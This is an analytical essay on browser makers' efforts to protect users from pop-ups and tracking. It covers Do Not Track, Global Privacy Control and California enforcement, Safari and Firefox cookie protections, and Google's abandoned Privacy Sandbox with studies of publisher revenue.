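Before Microsoft decided whether to block pop-ups by default, Nate Elliott of Jupiter Research predicted that doing so "would effectively kill pop-up advertising on the Web". But the advertising agencies interviewed for ClickZ's *An End to Pop-ups?* were calm. One said pop-ups made up well under 10% of its media spending and that it "wouldn't miss a beat" without them. Another put its share at perhaps 5%.

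Some people in the industry did object. In The Media Leader's *Microsoft Moves To Block Pop-Ups From Websites*, Jean-Paul Edwards of the agency Manning Gottlieb OMD said that a blanket ban on new windows "would seem like madness", because sites also used them for photographs and sign-in panels. The click test avoided much of this problem, since people usually click to open such windows.

Pop-ups declined, as Elliott had predicted, but the decline began before Microsoft's update. Stanford University's *Dealing with Pop-ups* cites Nielsen figures showing that they rose from 1.4% of web advertisements in December 2001 to 8.7% in July 2003, then fell to 6.3% by that December. The toolbars and publishers' decisions to stop selling pop-ups may have contributed to the fall. The Indian trade magazine afaqs! later reported an estimate that pop-ups in India had fallen from 15% to 2% of online display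 advertising. It said the decline began in 2004–2005 and mainly credited the blockers in browsers.

Online advertising as a whole grew. The industry's trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, and the accountants PwC put American online advertising revenue at $2.99 billion in the second quarter of 2005 (IAB 2005). That was 26% more than a year earlier, when Internet Explorer did not yet block pop-ups by default. The industry was recovering from the dot-com crash and might have grown faster with pop-ups, and some small sites may have lost a lot of money. But the agencies were right that the industry could manage without pop-ups.

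### How much of this was competition?

Competition clearly helped. EarthLink made pop-up blocking a reason to choose its service and embarrassed AOL in national newspapers. Netscape's users could get nearly the same browser from Mozilla, with the pop-up blocking that Netscape lacked.

The market view relies on people switching browsers, though, and few did. Opera could block pop-ups at least three years before Internet Explorer did so by default, yet Internet Explorer kept nearly all its users. The more serious competition came from toolbars such as Google's, which added blocking to the browser people already had. These toolbars depended on Microsoft letting outside programs change how Internet Explorer behaved, so this case fits Dash's argument for "unlocked" browsers at least as well as the market view.

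Having a blocker available wasn't enough, either. ClickZ's *Pop-Ups Under Siege* reports that only 13% of EarthLink's subscribers downloaded its free blocker in the first year. Weather.com and NYTimes.com both said in August 2003 that they had seen no effect from internet providers' blockers. Nearly everyone disliked pop-ups, but most people didn't take the small step of installing a blocker, so Microsoft's default protected people who would never have looked for one.

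Microsoft also had a security reason to block pop-ups, which had little to do with rival browsers. Attackers were taking over Windows computers, and Service Pack 2 was mainly an attempt to stop them. Chor's *IE in Windows XP SP2* lists pop-up blocking among the changes that gave users more control over their browsing. The post describes a site that prompts the user to install a program, responds to "no" with another message, and then repeats the prompt until the user gives in. A browser that opened less by itself gave users fewer chances to make such mistakes. Microsoft sold Windows, so making it safer was good for its main business.

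### Why it was a fairly easy win

Four conditions made it easier for browser makers to side with users over pop-ups than over many other things:

- The harm was visible. When the women's website iVillage surveyed its users, 92.5% named pop-ups as their least favourite part of the site. They could also tell immediately whether a blocker worked.
- Browser makers had little revenue at stake. AOL gave up an expected $30 million, which is a lot of money but very little beside its parent's revenue of roughly $40 billion a year. Google sold text advertisements and lost nothing when its toolbar blocked other companies' pop-ups.
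- Rivals already offered the feature, so users and reviewers could see that it was possible and that the web still worked.
- The remedy needed no cooperation from websites. Only the browser can open a browser window, so it could simply refuse. Sites that wanted to open windows had to adapt to the browser's rule.

One case can't show which of these were necessary, but the timing suggests that revenue mattered a great deal. Netscape had the code for blocking pop-ups in August 2002 but left it out while AOL was still selling them. It put the feature back two months after AOL announced that it would stop accepting pop-ups from other companies. Microsoft turned blocking on by default only after MSN in America had stopped selling pop-ups. However, pressure from rivals was growing over the same months, so the revenue may not have been decisive.

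The companies may also have given up less than it seems, because advertisers could interrupt people in other ways. The main replacement was the floating advertisement, or overlay, which covers the text without opening a new window. Stanford University's page lists overlays at $5 to $30 per thousand, not far below pop-ups. MSN encouraged the shift when it stopped selling pop-ups in Britain. In *NewsLine Column*, its marketing manager, Anthony, recommended formats with sound and moving images, which she said could have much greater impact.

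The click test can't stop an overlay, because the script never calls "window.open". An overlay also works much like a menu or an enlarged photograph, since each is a part of the page drawn on top of other parts. Blocking overlays therefore requires somebody to decide which parts of a page are advertising, and which advertising is bad enough to remove. Chrome began doing some of this in 2018 with a built-in filter based on the standards of an industry group, the Coalition for Better Ads. Users still gained something from the change from pop-ups to overlays, because an overlay disappears when they leave the page, whereas pop-ups could leave a pile of windows to close.

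## Can a browser protect people by asking websites to stop? Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

A browser can block a pop-up without help from the website. Tracking is harder to stop, because much of it happens on computers the browser doesn't control. Once an ad company's server receives a request, the company decides what to record, how long to keep it and whether to sell it.

Browser makers have also tried asking websites not to track people. No law required websites to obey Do Not Track, introduced in 2009, and almost every website ignored it. Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, sends nearly the same message, but a company that ignores it may be breaking Californian law. More websites comply with it, although only about half of the sites that researchers can check respond correctly.

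### A request with nothing behind it

Do Not Track (DNT) is one line, "DNT: 1", which the browser adds to every request. It means that the user doesn't want companies to track them. The line doesn't block anything, so the request to ads.example still arrives with its cookie and IP address, and the company can use them as before.

Do Not Track began as a stronger proposal. *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) traces it to 2007, when campaigners asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection regulator, for a list of companies that track people. The list would have been modelled on the national Do Not Call list. Browsers could have refused to contact any company on it, but the proposal was never adopted.

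In July 2009, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian and his colleague Sid Stamm built a Firefox add-on that instead asked websites not to track the user. It sent two lines, one refusing targeted advertisements and one refusing tracking, because many advertising companies let people opt out of targeting but still collected their data. Other developers later dropped the line about advertisements. Stamm wrote the first version in a few minutes. Soghoian pointed out in 2011 that the hard part was what advertising networks would do when they received the message, and none had agreed even to look for it.

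The FTC endorsed Do Not Track in 2010, and EFF recalls that people proposed it as an alternative to regulation. Firefox added the setting in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March, Safari in April and Chrome in November 2012. In September 2011, W3C formed a working group to standardise the signal and agree what websites should do when they received it. Its members included advertising companies, publishers, browser makers and campaigners. If they had agreed, the FTC might have been able to fine companies that adopted the standard and then broke it, but companies that made no such promise would have faced little risk.

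### The dispute over Internet Explorer 10

In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send "DNT: 1" by default. It later explained that people would see a list of "express settings", which included turning on Do Not Track, and could accept or customise the list.

The W3C group's draft standard allowed a browser to send the signal only when it reflected "a deliberate choice by the user". Roy Fielding, an editor of both the draft and the HTTP standard, thought Microsoft was breaking this rule. He changed the default configuration of Apache, then the most widely used web server, so that it deleted the DNT line from any Internet Explorer 10 request. Site owners using that configuration could not tell when an Internet Explorer 10 user had objected to tracking, even if they wanted to respect the objection. In October, Yahoo announced that it would also ignore the signal from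 Internet Explorer 10.

They argued that a default doesn't express the user's choice. A website that receives "DNT: 1" from Internet Explorer 10 can't tell someone who objects to tracking from someone who clicked through the setup screen. If the signal is supposed to mean that a person objects, sending it for people who have never thought about tracking makes it less believable for everyone.

Money probably mattered too. An opt-out that a minority of people look for and switch on costs advertisers little, but one that covers every user of a major browser costs them a lot.

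European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, answered the argument in *The Microsoft IE10 Do Not Track “controversy”* (2012). It said that ignoring the signal from every Internet Explorer 10 user also meant ignoring people who had deliberately turned it on or had picked the browser because of its default. Someone who read the setup screen and agreed to it had arguably made a choice. EDRi also argued that the standard should make "DNT: 1" the default, since surveys found that a clear majority of internet users were uncomfortable with tracking. Failing that, browsers could ask each person the first time they opened the browser.

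I think EDRi had the stronger argument, mainly because sending no signal was also a default. Under the draft, companies could in practice track anyone whose browser sent no signal. Most of those people hadn't made a deliberate choice either, so the missing signal can't express consent if a default can't express an objection. Fielding's change had the same weakness, since it decided for website owners who never looked at their configuration. But he was right that Microsoft's default departed from the draft's intention, and asking everyone when they first opened the browser would have met his objection.

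The dispute over Microsoft's default may have damaged Do Not Track, but it can't fully explain why the signal failed. In February 2012, three months before Microsoft's announcement, the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main trade organisation, had publicly promised to act on browsers' Do Not Track signals, and the default gave its members a reason to back out. Microsoft removed that objection when it dropped the default in April 2015, but websites still didn't take up the signal. Twitter, which had honoured it, stopped in 2017.

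### Why Do Not Track failed

The W3C talks stalled in 2012, and the Digital Advertising Alliance left the following year. In 2015, the W3C working group published two proposed standards, one for the signal and one for how websites should respond. EFF supported the first but opposed the second, because it thought its loopholes would let companies claim to honour DNT while tracking people on a large scale. The working group closed in January 2019, saying that too few companies had adopted its work and that there was no sign more would.

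Apple removed the setting from Safari that March. It said that relatively few browsers sent the line, so sending it could make a browser slightly easier for companies to recognise and track. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

The usual explanation, and the lesson dxsrc (2026) draws in *Do Not Track*, is that companies faced no consequences for refusing. They also had a good reason to refuse, because tracking let them charge more for advertisements. A company that stopped on its own would lose income to rivals that carried on. It would also gain little goodwill from users, because they can't see whether a site has honoured their request, whereas they could tell immediately whether a site used pop-ups.

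Another explanation is that nobody agreed what "tracking" meant. EFF defined it as keeping information that could connect records of what a person does or reads, with exceptions for a site's own records and for companies that measure its traffic. According to EDRi, advertising lobbyists wanted DNT to stop companies only from showing targeted advertisements, not from collecting the data. Reddit and Twitter both cited the lack of an agreed standard to explain why they ignored the signal. But Medium and Pinterest were still honouring DNT in 2020 without an agreed standard, so companies that wanted to honour it evidently could. I suspect the disagreement lasted so long partly because advertisers lost nothing from the delay.

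This is a problem for the bargain view. Browser makers negotiated for their users in public, at the kind of body Nottingham recommends, and got almost nothing. They had little leverage as long as they were only asking. EFF tried adding a threat with Privacy Badger, an extension that blocks trackers unless the company behind them publishes a promise to honour DNT. Few advertisers made the promise, perhaps because few people had installed the extension. Browser makers eventually began blocking trackers themselves.

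### The same signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in nearly the same way. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, and scripts on the page can read the same setting. There is no opposite message, and a server must treat "Sec-GPC: 0" as if the line were missing (Rijo, *Explaining GPC*, 2026). Sebastian Zimmeck, one of GPC's creators, compares it to a little robot that presses the opt-out button on each website (*Background and Development of Global Privacy Control*, 2026).

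By the time GPC was developed, Californians had gained a legal right to make the request it sends. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 lets them tell a business not to sell or share their personal information. "Sharing" includes passing it on for advertising based on what someone does across different companies' sites. In August 2020, California's attorney general adopted rules on opt-out preference signals, which make this request automatically for the user. A coalition that included EFF, Mozilla and the browser makers Brave and DuckDuckGo developed GPC the same year, and in January 2021 the attorney general confirmed that it met the rules. *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* (Kim and Grenda, 2026) sets out this timeline for the state's privacy regulator.

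DNT lacked a penalty and a definition. The law supplied both for GPC, so GPC is a poor test of which one mattered more.

The definition is also narrower than many users might expect. A website that receives the signal can still keep its own records of what users do and pass their data to a "service provider", a contractor that agrees not to use the data for its own purposes. The law covers only businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as having revenue of at least $25 million a year or making at least half their money from selling Californians' data.

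Within those limits, the signal is quite powerful. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) gives the example of Noelle, whose account settings at an online shop allow it to sell her data. When she turns on GPC and signs in, the shop can link the signal to her, so it must stop selling her data, including any it sells offline. It may point out that her account settings differ and ask whether she consents to the sale, but it can't let the old setting override the signal. If she later signs in from a device without GPC, the shop can't treat the missing signal as a change of mind.

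The argument about defaults hasn't entirely ended. The proposed rules require a browser to make clear, in its settings or in public statements, that the signal is meant to opt the user out, which is a weaker requirement than a deliberate choice by each user. Kim and Grenda list "the presumption of consumer's intent" among the concerns people raised with the agency.

Other American states have similar rules. Rijo found counts from eight to twelve states, depending on whether they include laws that aren't fully in force.

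### What happens to companies that ignore it

California's attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, can both act against companies. The table lists the main cases in which they alleged that a company had failed to honour opt-outs. The penalties up to March 2026 come from PPC Land, and the November cases come from CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) and *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), and from De La Torre's *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (2026).

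| Company | Date | Penalty | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored GPC |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Kept sending readers' data to advertisers after they opted out |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Ignored GPC |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied GPC only to the device that sent it, even for people signed in to an account |
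| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million | Ignored GPC |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Ignored opt-out signals and falsely stated that it didn't sell or share data |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals, and loaded a Meta tracker when people clicked "Decline All" |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Ignored opt-out signals and made opting out needlessly difficult |

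These fines are small for large companies. FedEx takes in more than $80 billion a year, so its fine is less than half an hour's revenue. The orders that come with the fines may matter more. Hertz must list the trackers on its sites and apps, test every quarter whether opt-outs work on different browsers and phones, and count opt-out signals in the figures it publishes on opt-out requests. CalPrivacy fined the clothing company Filson only $217,987, after the company showed it couldn't afford a multi-million-dollar penalty. But the agency also ordered Filson to stop selling data from Californians' devices to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until Filson could certify that it was following the rules.

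Enforcement is becoming more frequent, with four of these decisions reported in November 2026 alone. CalPrivacy and Minnesota ran the Polaris investigation jointly, and it also led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law. Even so, the decisions cover only a handful of the thousands of companies that receive the signal.

### How many sites comply

Researchers can't inspect a company's databases to see whether it has stopped selling somebody's data, so they turn on GPC, visit sites and look for outward signs of compliance. Many sites record a visitor's choice in a "privacy string", a short code that advertising companies' scripts can read. If the browser sends GPC but the string still shows that the visitor hasn't opted out, the signal hasn't been handled correctly.

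Hausladen, Wang and colleagues checked 11,708 sites for four such records in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025). Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had any of them. Among those that did, the share that correctly registered the opt-out in every record they used was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. Zimmeck, one of the researchers, has an interest in GPC's success, but these results are unfavorable to it.

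The newest study, *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026), gives a similar figure. Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites four times from Californian addresses between August and November 2025, first with an ordinary browser and then opting out in three ways: by GPC, by the sites' own consent software, and by inserting privacy strings directly. With GPC on, 46.6% of the 1,310 sites using an older string set it to "opted out", and 47.2% of the 1,092 sites using its replacement did the same. Hausladen and colleagues had found only 15% for the newer string in April 2024. The samples differ, but an improvement that large is probably real.

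Aziz and Wilson also looked for tracking pixels, invisible one-dot images that signal a visit when the browser loads them. Whichever way they opted out, 57% to 64% of the sites they compared loaded fewer pixels, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. GPC was more convenient than opting out through a site's own consent software, but less effective at passing the choice on to advertisers.

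Aziz and Wilson found that in the first round of visits, 82.7% of the advertisers that sites contacted never received a privacy string. Those advertisers could still learn of a GPC user's choice, because the browser attaches the GPC line to requests it sends them directly. But most advertisers' scripts never checked the browser's GPC setting or either string. Some companies may not have needed to check, if they were acting as service providers. Outsiders can't tell, because those contracts are private.

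Companies' own figures at least show that people use GPC. W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), a request for technical review of the standard, cites Amazon's disclosure that it received about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025. Most came from visits with GPC already on, and one person can account for many of them. The document also reports that more than 385,000 websites declare support for GPC by publishing a small file. Rijo points out that the file shows only that a site's operator knows about the signal, not that the site complies.

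### Where the 86% figure comes from

The often repeated claim that Google ignored GPC in 86% of cases across 7,634 websites comes from a March 2026 audit by webXray. The company's founder, Timothy Libert, formerly led work on cookie policy at Google. According to PPC Land, webXray visited each site twice from a home internet address in California, using an ordinary copy of Chrome, once with GPC on and once with it off. It then divided the number of Google advertising cookies set with GPC on by the number set with it off.

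The 86% figure means that turning GPC on reduced the number of Google's advertising cookies by only 14%. It isn't the share of websites, or of people, for whom Google ignored the signal. WebXray counted 11,021 of these cookies with the signal on, which implies about 12,800 with it off. The same calculation gave 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Across all companies, 55% of the sites set at least one advertising cookie despite the signal. The numbers may have changed slightly after release, since MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026) reported 7,587 sites and 87% for Google on the day the audit came out.

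All three companies disputed the findings. In The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the audit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work", and Microsoft said it needed some cookies for operational purposes. Meta called the audit a marketing ploy. WebXray does have a commercial interest in such findings, because its customers include lawyers looking for privacy violations, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes.

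The companies have a point about the law. Aziz and Wilson explain that the CCPA restricts selling and sharing data, not setting cookies. According to Rijo's summary of Google's documentation, Google switches to "restricted data processing" and shows only non-personalised advertisements when it receives a GPC signal from a state where GPC applies. If so, Google could set a cookie and still obey the law. The audit can't test whether Google restricts its processing, because that happens on Google's computers.

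But users can't test it either, so they have to trust Google. WebXray's proposed remedy would let anyone check, because Google's server would refuse the request and set no cookie. The audit is good evidence that Google continues to set advertising cookies for people who have opted out, but much weaker evidence of how often Google breaks the law.

Meta's case is easier to judge because the code it gives websites to install doesn't check for GPC. The code loads regardless of the user's choice unless the site's owner prevents it. WebXray says two extra lines of code would fix this.

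### Making browsers offer the signal

Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offered GPC for years while Chrome, Edge and Safari did not. Users of those three could install an extension to add it, but most people don't. Leaving it out looks like a failure of the loyalty test, because rival browsers had shown that GPC was easy to provide and did no harm to the web. Apple has a partial excuse, because Safari already blocked a lot of tracking by other means.

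California's Opt Me Out Act (AB 566), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires every browser to include an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. It covers browsers on phones as well as computers (Mahoney, 2026, *California's Opt Me Out Act*, CalPrivacy). The setting must be easy for an ordinary person to find, and the browser's maker must explain what it does. A browser maker isn't liable if a website ignores the signal, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An April 2025 version of the bill, which the California Assembly analysed, also covered phone operating systems. The final law doesn't, so a person's choice in the browser doesn't have to apply to apps on the same phone.

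The law had an effect before it came into force. A developer on Chromium, the open project behind Chrome, proposed adding GPC because other browsers had it and California would soon require it. In January 2026, Czarnecki announced a first version in *Intent to Prototype*, which did not yet include a setting for users. Microsoft began adding the option to Edge in October (Marteklas, 2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale*), and Apple followed in November with a test version of Safari. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found that GPC worked in Safari but was off by default. Apple had put the setting under "Advanced", while its own anti-tracking features were under "Privacy".

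AB 566 requires browser makers to offer a setting but not to turn it on by default. This could matter a lot, given how few people installed pop-up blockers before they became the default. DuckDuckGo found in 2018 that about 23% of American adults had enabled Do Not Track, which suggests that a sizeable minority of people, but not most, may turn on a simple privacy setting.

Advertisers also worry about how browser makers will use their discretion. NAI (2025), an advertising trade group, told the agency that makers of popular browsers often have conflicting business interests and could offer the signal in ways that disadvantage smaller companies. NAI's members could lose a lot from GPC, but the concern is reasonable because Google both makes the leading browser and competes with other companies that would receive its signals.

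CalPrivacy began formal work on new rules on 4 December 2026. The rules would name GPC explicitly, require more reporting on opt-outs, and make businesses honour the signal before they load any tracker used to sell or share data (CalPrivacy, 2026). At present a tracker can start, and may send data, before a site's consent software has processed the signal. The public can comment until 20 January 2027, so browser makers will have to offer the signal before the agency settles these rules.

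Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported in August that Google will probably show the setting only where the law requires it. Many people had expected California's law to help users elsewhere too, because browser makers usually ship the same features everywhere. Some Californians could also miss out. In a letter to state attorneys general, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that CalPrivacy staff had told his office that Californians keep their right to opt out wherever they are. But if Chrome goes by location, a Californian on holiday might not find the setting.

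Chrome still offers Do Not Track. In August, Zimmeck showed CalPrivacy's board the setting in a version of Chrome from the previous month. This makes it harder for Google to argue convincingly that a GPC switch would mislead people in places where websites may lawfully ignore it.

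## Can a company that sells advertising protect people from tracking?

A browser can stop sending third-party cookies without anyone's permission. According to an article from the University of Oxford, the makers of Safari and Firefox turned to protections that didn't rely on trackers' cooperation after Do Not Track failed. Google promised in 2020 to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years, but it postponed the change several times and abandoned the plan in 2025.

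Google runs a large business placing ads on other companies' websites, and Apple and Mozilla don't. This explains much of the difference in how they have handled tracking, but Google also had some good reasons for its approach, and both Apple and Mozilla have advertising income too.

### The rule that browsers ignored

The first formal cookie standard would have prevented much of the problem. Lou Montulli of Netscape, who had invented the cookie in 1994, wrote the standard with David Kristol of Bell Labs for the IETF, which published it in February 1997. It distinguished requests that users could check beforehand, such as one made by clicking a link, from "unverifiable" ones, such as a browser's automatic request for an image on a page. Browsers weren't supposed to use cookies in unverifiable requests to unrelated sites, though browser makers could offer a setting, off by default, that allowed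 it.

Netscape and Microsoft, which made nearly all the browsers people used, kept accepting third-party cookies. IETF standards are voluntary, and many sites already relied on how existing browsers worked. Advertising networks also objected to the rule, including DoubleClick, which Google later bought. Montulli himself came to defend Netscape's decision. He argued that advertisers who lost cookies would track people by other means that users couldn't see or delete, and that websites needed the advertising income. In 2011 the IETF dropped the rule and let each browser maker decide how to handle third-party cookies.

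Microsoft tried a compromise in 2001. Internet Explorer 6 blocked third-party cookies by default unless the company setting them also sent a short privacy policy in code. But the browser didn't check whether the policy was true, or whether the text was a policy at all. Google's servers sent text stating that it was not a privacy policy, and Internet Explorer still accepted the cookies.

Apple was stricter. From its first release in 2003, Safari blocked cookies from companies whose own sites the user hadn't visited. In 2012, the researcher Jonathan Mayer found that Google had been getting around the block with an invisible form, which Safari treated as something the user had submitted. Google paid $22.5 million to settle the FTC's charge that it had misled Safari users by telling them the browser's default settings would block its tracking cookies.

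### How Safari and Firefox keep sites apart

Safari's original rule did little about companies such as Facebook and Google, whose own sites nearly everyone visits. In 2017, Apple added Intelligent Tracking Prevention. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), a paper on a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, calls it the first major change in browsers' treatment of tracking. It originally worked like this:

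1. Safari counted, on the user's own device, how many different sites each outside company appeared on.
2. A machine-learning model used these counts to judge whether the company could track people between sites.
3. If it could, its cookies worked on other companies' sites only for 24 hours after the user last visited its own site. After that, Safari gave the company a separate cookie for each site, and after 30 days without a visit it deleted the company's cookies.

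Apple removed the 24-hour allowance in 2018, but the design had another weakness. Each copy of Safari built its list of restricted companies from its own user's browsing, so the list was a rough record of the sites that person had visited. In January 2020, Google's security researchers showed that websites could probe the list and learn something about a visitor's history. Apple fixed the flaws they had reported, and that March it began blocking all third-party cookies. This left websites much less to probe, because every copy of Safari now treated these cookies the same way.

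Mozilla started with a public list of known trackers, which a company called Disconnect maintains. Enhanced Tracking Protection, which Mozilla turned on for all Firefox users in September 2019, blocks third-party cookies from the trackers on that list. Anyone can read the list and object to an entry, which nobody could do with Safari's model, but a tracker that isn't on the list gets through.

Mozilla closed that gap with Total Cookie Protection, which became the default on computers in June 2022. Browsers normally file a cookie under the name of the company that set it. Firefox files it under both that company's name and the name of the site in the address bar. Suppose ads.example sets the cookie "visitor=7f3a" while someone reads news.example. When the same person opens a shoe shop's site, Firefox looks for a cookie filed under both ads.example and the shop. It finds none to send, so ads.example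 sets a new one, perhaps "visitor=b912", and can't tell from the two cookies that they belong to the same person. Each cookie still works on the site where it was set, so a chat window or shopping basket from an outside company doesn't break.

### How trackers responded

Some trackers found other means, as Montulli had expected. One is fingerprinting, in which a script reads details such as the screen size, the time zone, the installed fonts and exactly how the graphics chip draws a hidden picture. No single detail identifies anyone, but the combination is often unusual enough for a company to recognise the same browser on another site. Users can't delete a fingerprint as they can a cookie. Firefox blocks scripts from companies known to use fingerprinting, and Safari gives websites simplified information, for instance by reporting only the fonts that came with the device.

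Trackers can also operate under the publisher's domain name. The owner of news.example can set the domain name system, the internet's address book, to direct visitors to metrics.news.example to a computer belonging to ads.example. Because the address belongs to news.example, the browser treats the tracker's cookies as first-party. It may also send the tracker some cookies meant only for news.example, including the one that keeps the reader signed in. Researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere found this arrangement on about a tenth of the 10,000 most popular sites in 2021. To connect a reader's visits across sites, the tracker still needs something like an email address or a fingerprint. Safari now deletes many of these cookies after seven days.

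Both browsers have removed the tracking method that worked on nearly everyone. Tracking continues, but they have made it less reliable and more expensive.

### Chrome's promise

Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (January 2020) announced that Google intended to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome "within two years". Google argued that "blunt approaches" such as simply blocking them undermined websites' income and encouraged fingerprinting. It would first develop replacements, under the name Privacy Sandbox, and would remove the cookies once these met the needs of "users, publishers, and advertisers". Google's promise to its users therefore depended on satisfying advertisers, a condition Apple and Mozilla had not set.

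The Sandbox was designed to move work from advertising companies' servers into the browser, which would release only limited or deliberately blurred results. One tool ran advertising auctions on the user's device, so a shop could show ads to its past visitors without learning who they were. Another gave advertisers a rough count of the sales an ad had led to.

The best-known tool, Topics, shared people's interests with advertising companies. Each week Chrome sorted the sites a person had visited into about 470 categories, such as cooking or tennis, and picked the top five. When an advertising company's script requested the visitor's interests, Chrome returned up to three topics, one from each of the previous three weeks. About one time in twenty it substituted a random topic, so no single topic was proof of a person's interests. A company could receive a topic only if it had recently encountered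 that browser on a site about that topic.

Under this system, ads.example would learn that a visitor liked cooking, but not which recipes they had read. This was clearly better for the visitor than a third-party cookie. However, *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which researchers combined topics over time to re-identify people or link their activity across sites. Safari and Firefox gave advertisers no list of interests.

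Topics could still have been a fair bargain if Google had removed the cookies. But Google released Topics to the public in 2023 and left the cookies in place, so advertisers could use both. Unless users turned Topics off, Chrome now reported their interests to advertisers without the protection from cookie tracking that was supposed to justify doing so.

### From two years to never

In June 2021, Google postponed the removal of cookies to 2023. Google's *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web* then announced a delay to the second half of 2024, and in April 2024 Google postponed the removal again, to early 2025.

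Three months later, Google announced that it would keep third-party cookies and ask users about them. In *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web*, Chavez (2024), the Google vice-president in charge of the project, stressed the feedback Google had received from regulators, publishers and the advertising industry. Computer Weekly quotes him as proposing to let people make "an informed choice". Meyer (2024), in *Google's cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite*, attributed the reversal to resistance from regulators and advertisers.

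A clear question about tracking could have protected many Chrome users. When Apple began making phone apps ask permission to track their users in 2021, very large numbers refused. Google never asked Chrome's users. *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) announced that April that Google had dropped its planned prompt, citing "divergent perspectives" in the industry, new uses of AI in security, and changes in regulation. These are reasons to be cautious about removing cookies for everybody, but they don't explain why Google shouldn't ask each user. The timing suggests one reason. Five days earlier, an American judge had ruled that Google illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology, so a change that hurt rival advertising companies would have looked especially bad.

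In October 2025, Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox, including Topics. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) gave "low levels of adoption" as one reason. The retired tools included IP Protection, a feature for hiding people's IP addresses that Chavez had promised Incognito users six months earlier. Google planned to remove the tools from Chrome in July 2026.

Adoption was low. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026 with a version of Chrome that recorded each use of the Sandbox. Google had approved 265 organisations to use its restricted tools, but only 50 used any Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 in the last. Google's own advertising domain, doubleclick.net, was the heaviest user at the start, but by the end it had abandoned every Sandbox tool except one type of cookie.

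Grib and colleagues conclude that the market began to leave the Sandbox well before Google abandoned it. But their measurements began two months after Google said cookies would stay, when advertisers had little reason to spend money on a replacement. Low adoption was therefore partly a result of Google's decision. Olejnik, who had followed the project since its beginning, when he was a member of the W3C TAG, called that decision "deeply troubling" in *Google won't kill third-party cookies after all*.

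### What publishers would lose

Google's strongest argument for moving slowly was that websites would lose money. Several experiments support it.

*Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) reports a test by Google on its 500 largest publishers. For 96 days, Google showed a small, random group of users only ads that didn't depend on third-party cookies, and compared the publishers' income from this group with their income from other users.

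The next test was much more open, because other companies could run their own comparisons. In early 2024, Chrome randomly assigned some of its users to one of three main groups. One kept cookies, one had the Sandbox instead, and one had neither. Google (2024) published results for Ad Manager and AdSense, its two services that sell ads on other companies' sites. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, brought together results from across the industry in *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025). Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* describes a study of 200 million ad impressions from sites that use the ad management firm Raptive.

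| Test | Publishers' ad revenue without cookies | Without cookies but with the Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and Korula, 2019 | −52% | Not tested |
| Google, Ad Manager, 2024 | −34% | −20% |
| Google, AdSense, 2024 | −21% | −18% |
| CMA, companies that sell ad space, 2024 | No single figure | About −30% per impression |
| Boston University, Raptive, 2024 | −35% (−66% in the EU) | About −34% |

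*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025), an earlier version of the Boston study, put the loss at 29.1%, so the exact figure depends on the analysis. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped pay for the research, but the random assignment makes the result fairly credible. On these figures, a site that depends on automated advertising could lose between a fifth and a third of the income it earns from showing those ads to Chrome users. Many news sites couldn't easily absorb that loss.

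The tests may exaggerate the effect of removing cookies altogether. Only a few users lost them, so advertisers could shift their spending to everyone else. If all Chrome users had lost them, advertisers would have had no better place to spend some of that money. The CMA lists displacement effects among the main weaknesses of the 2024 tests. But Ravichandran and Korula point out that advertisers might cut their total spending if ads worked less well. They also mention a study of a single publisher, by Marotta and colleagues, that found a loss of only 4%, though it is weaker evidence because it didn't assign users at random.

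The results for the Sandbox vary even more. It recovered about two-fifths of the lost income on Ad Manager, but only 4% in the Boston study. The Boston researchers blamed low adoption and slower-loading ads. One of them, Johnson, described a "chicken & egg" problem, in which the tools would work well only after companies had invested in them, but companies would invest only if the tools worked well.

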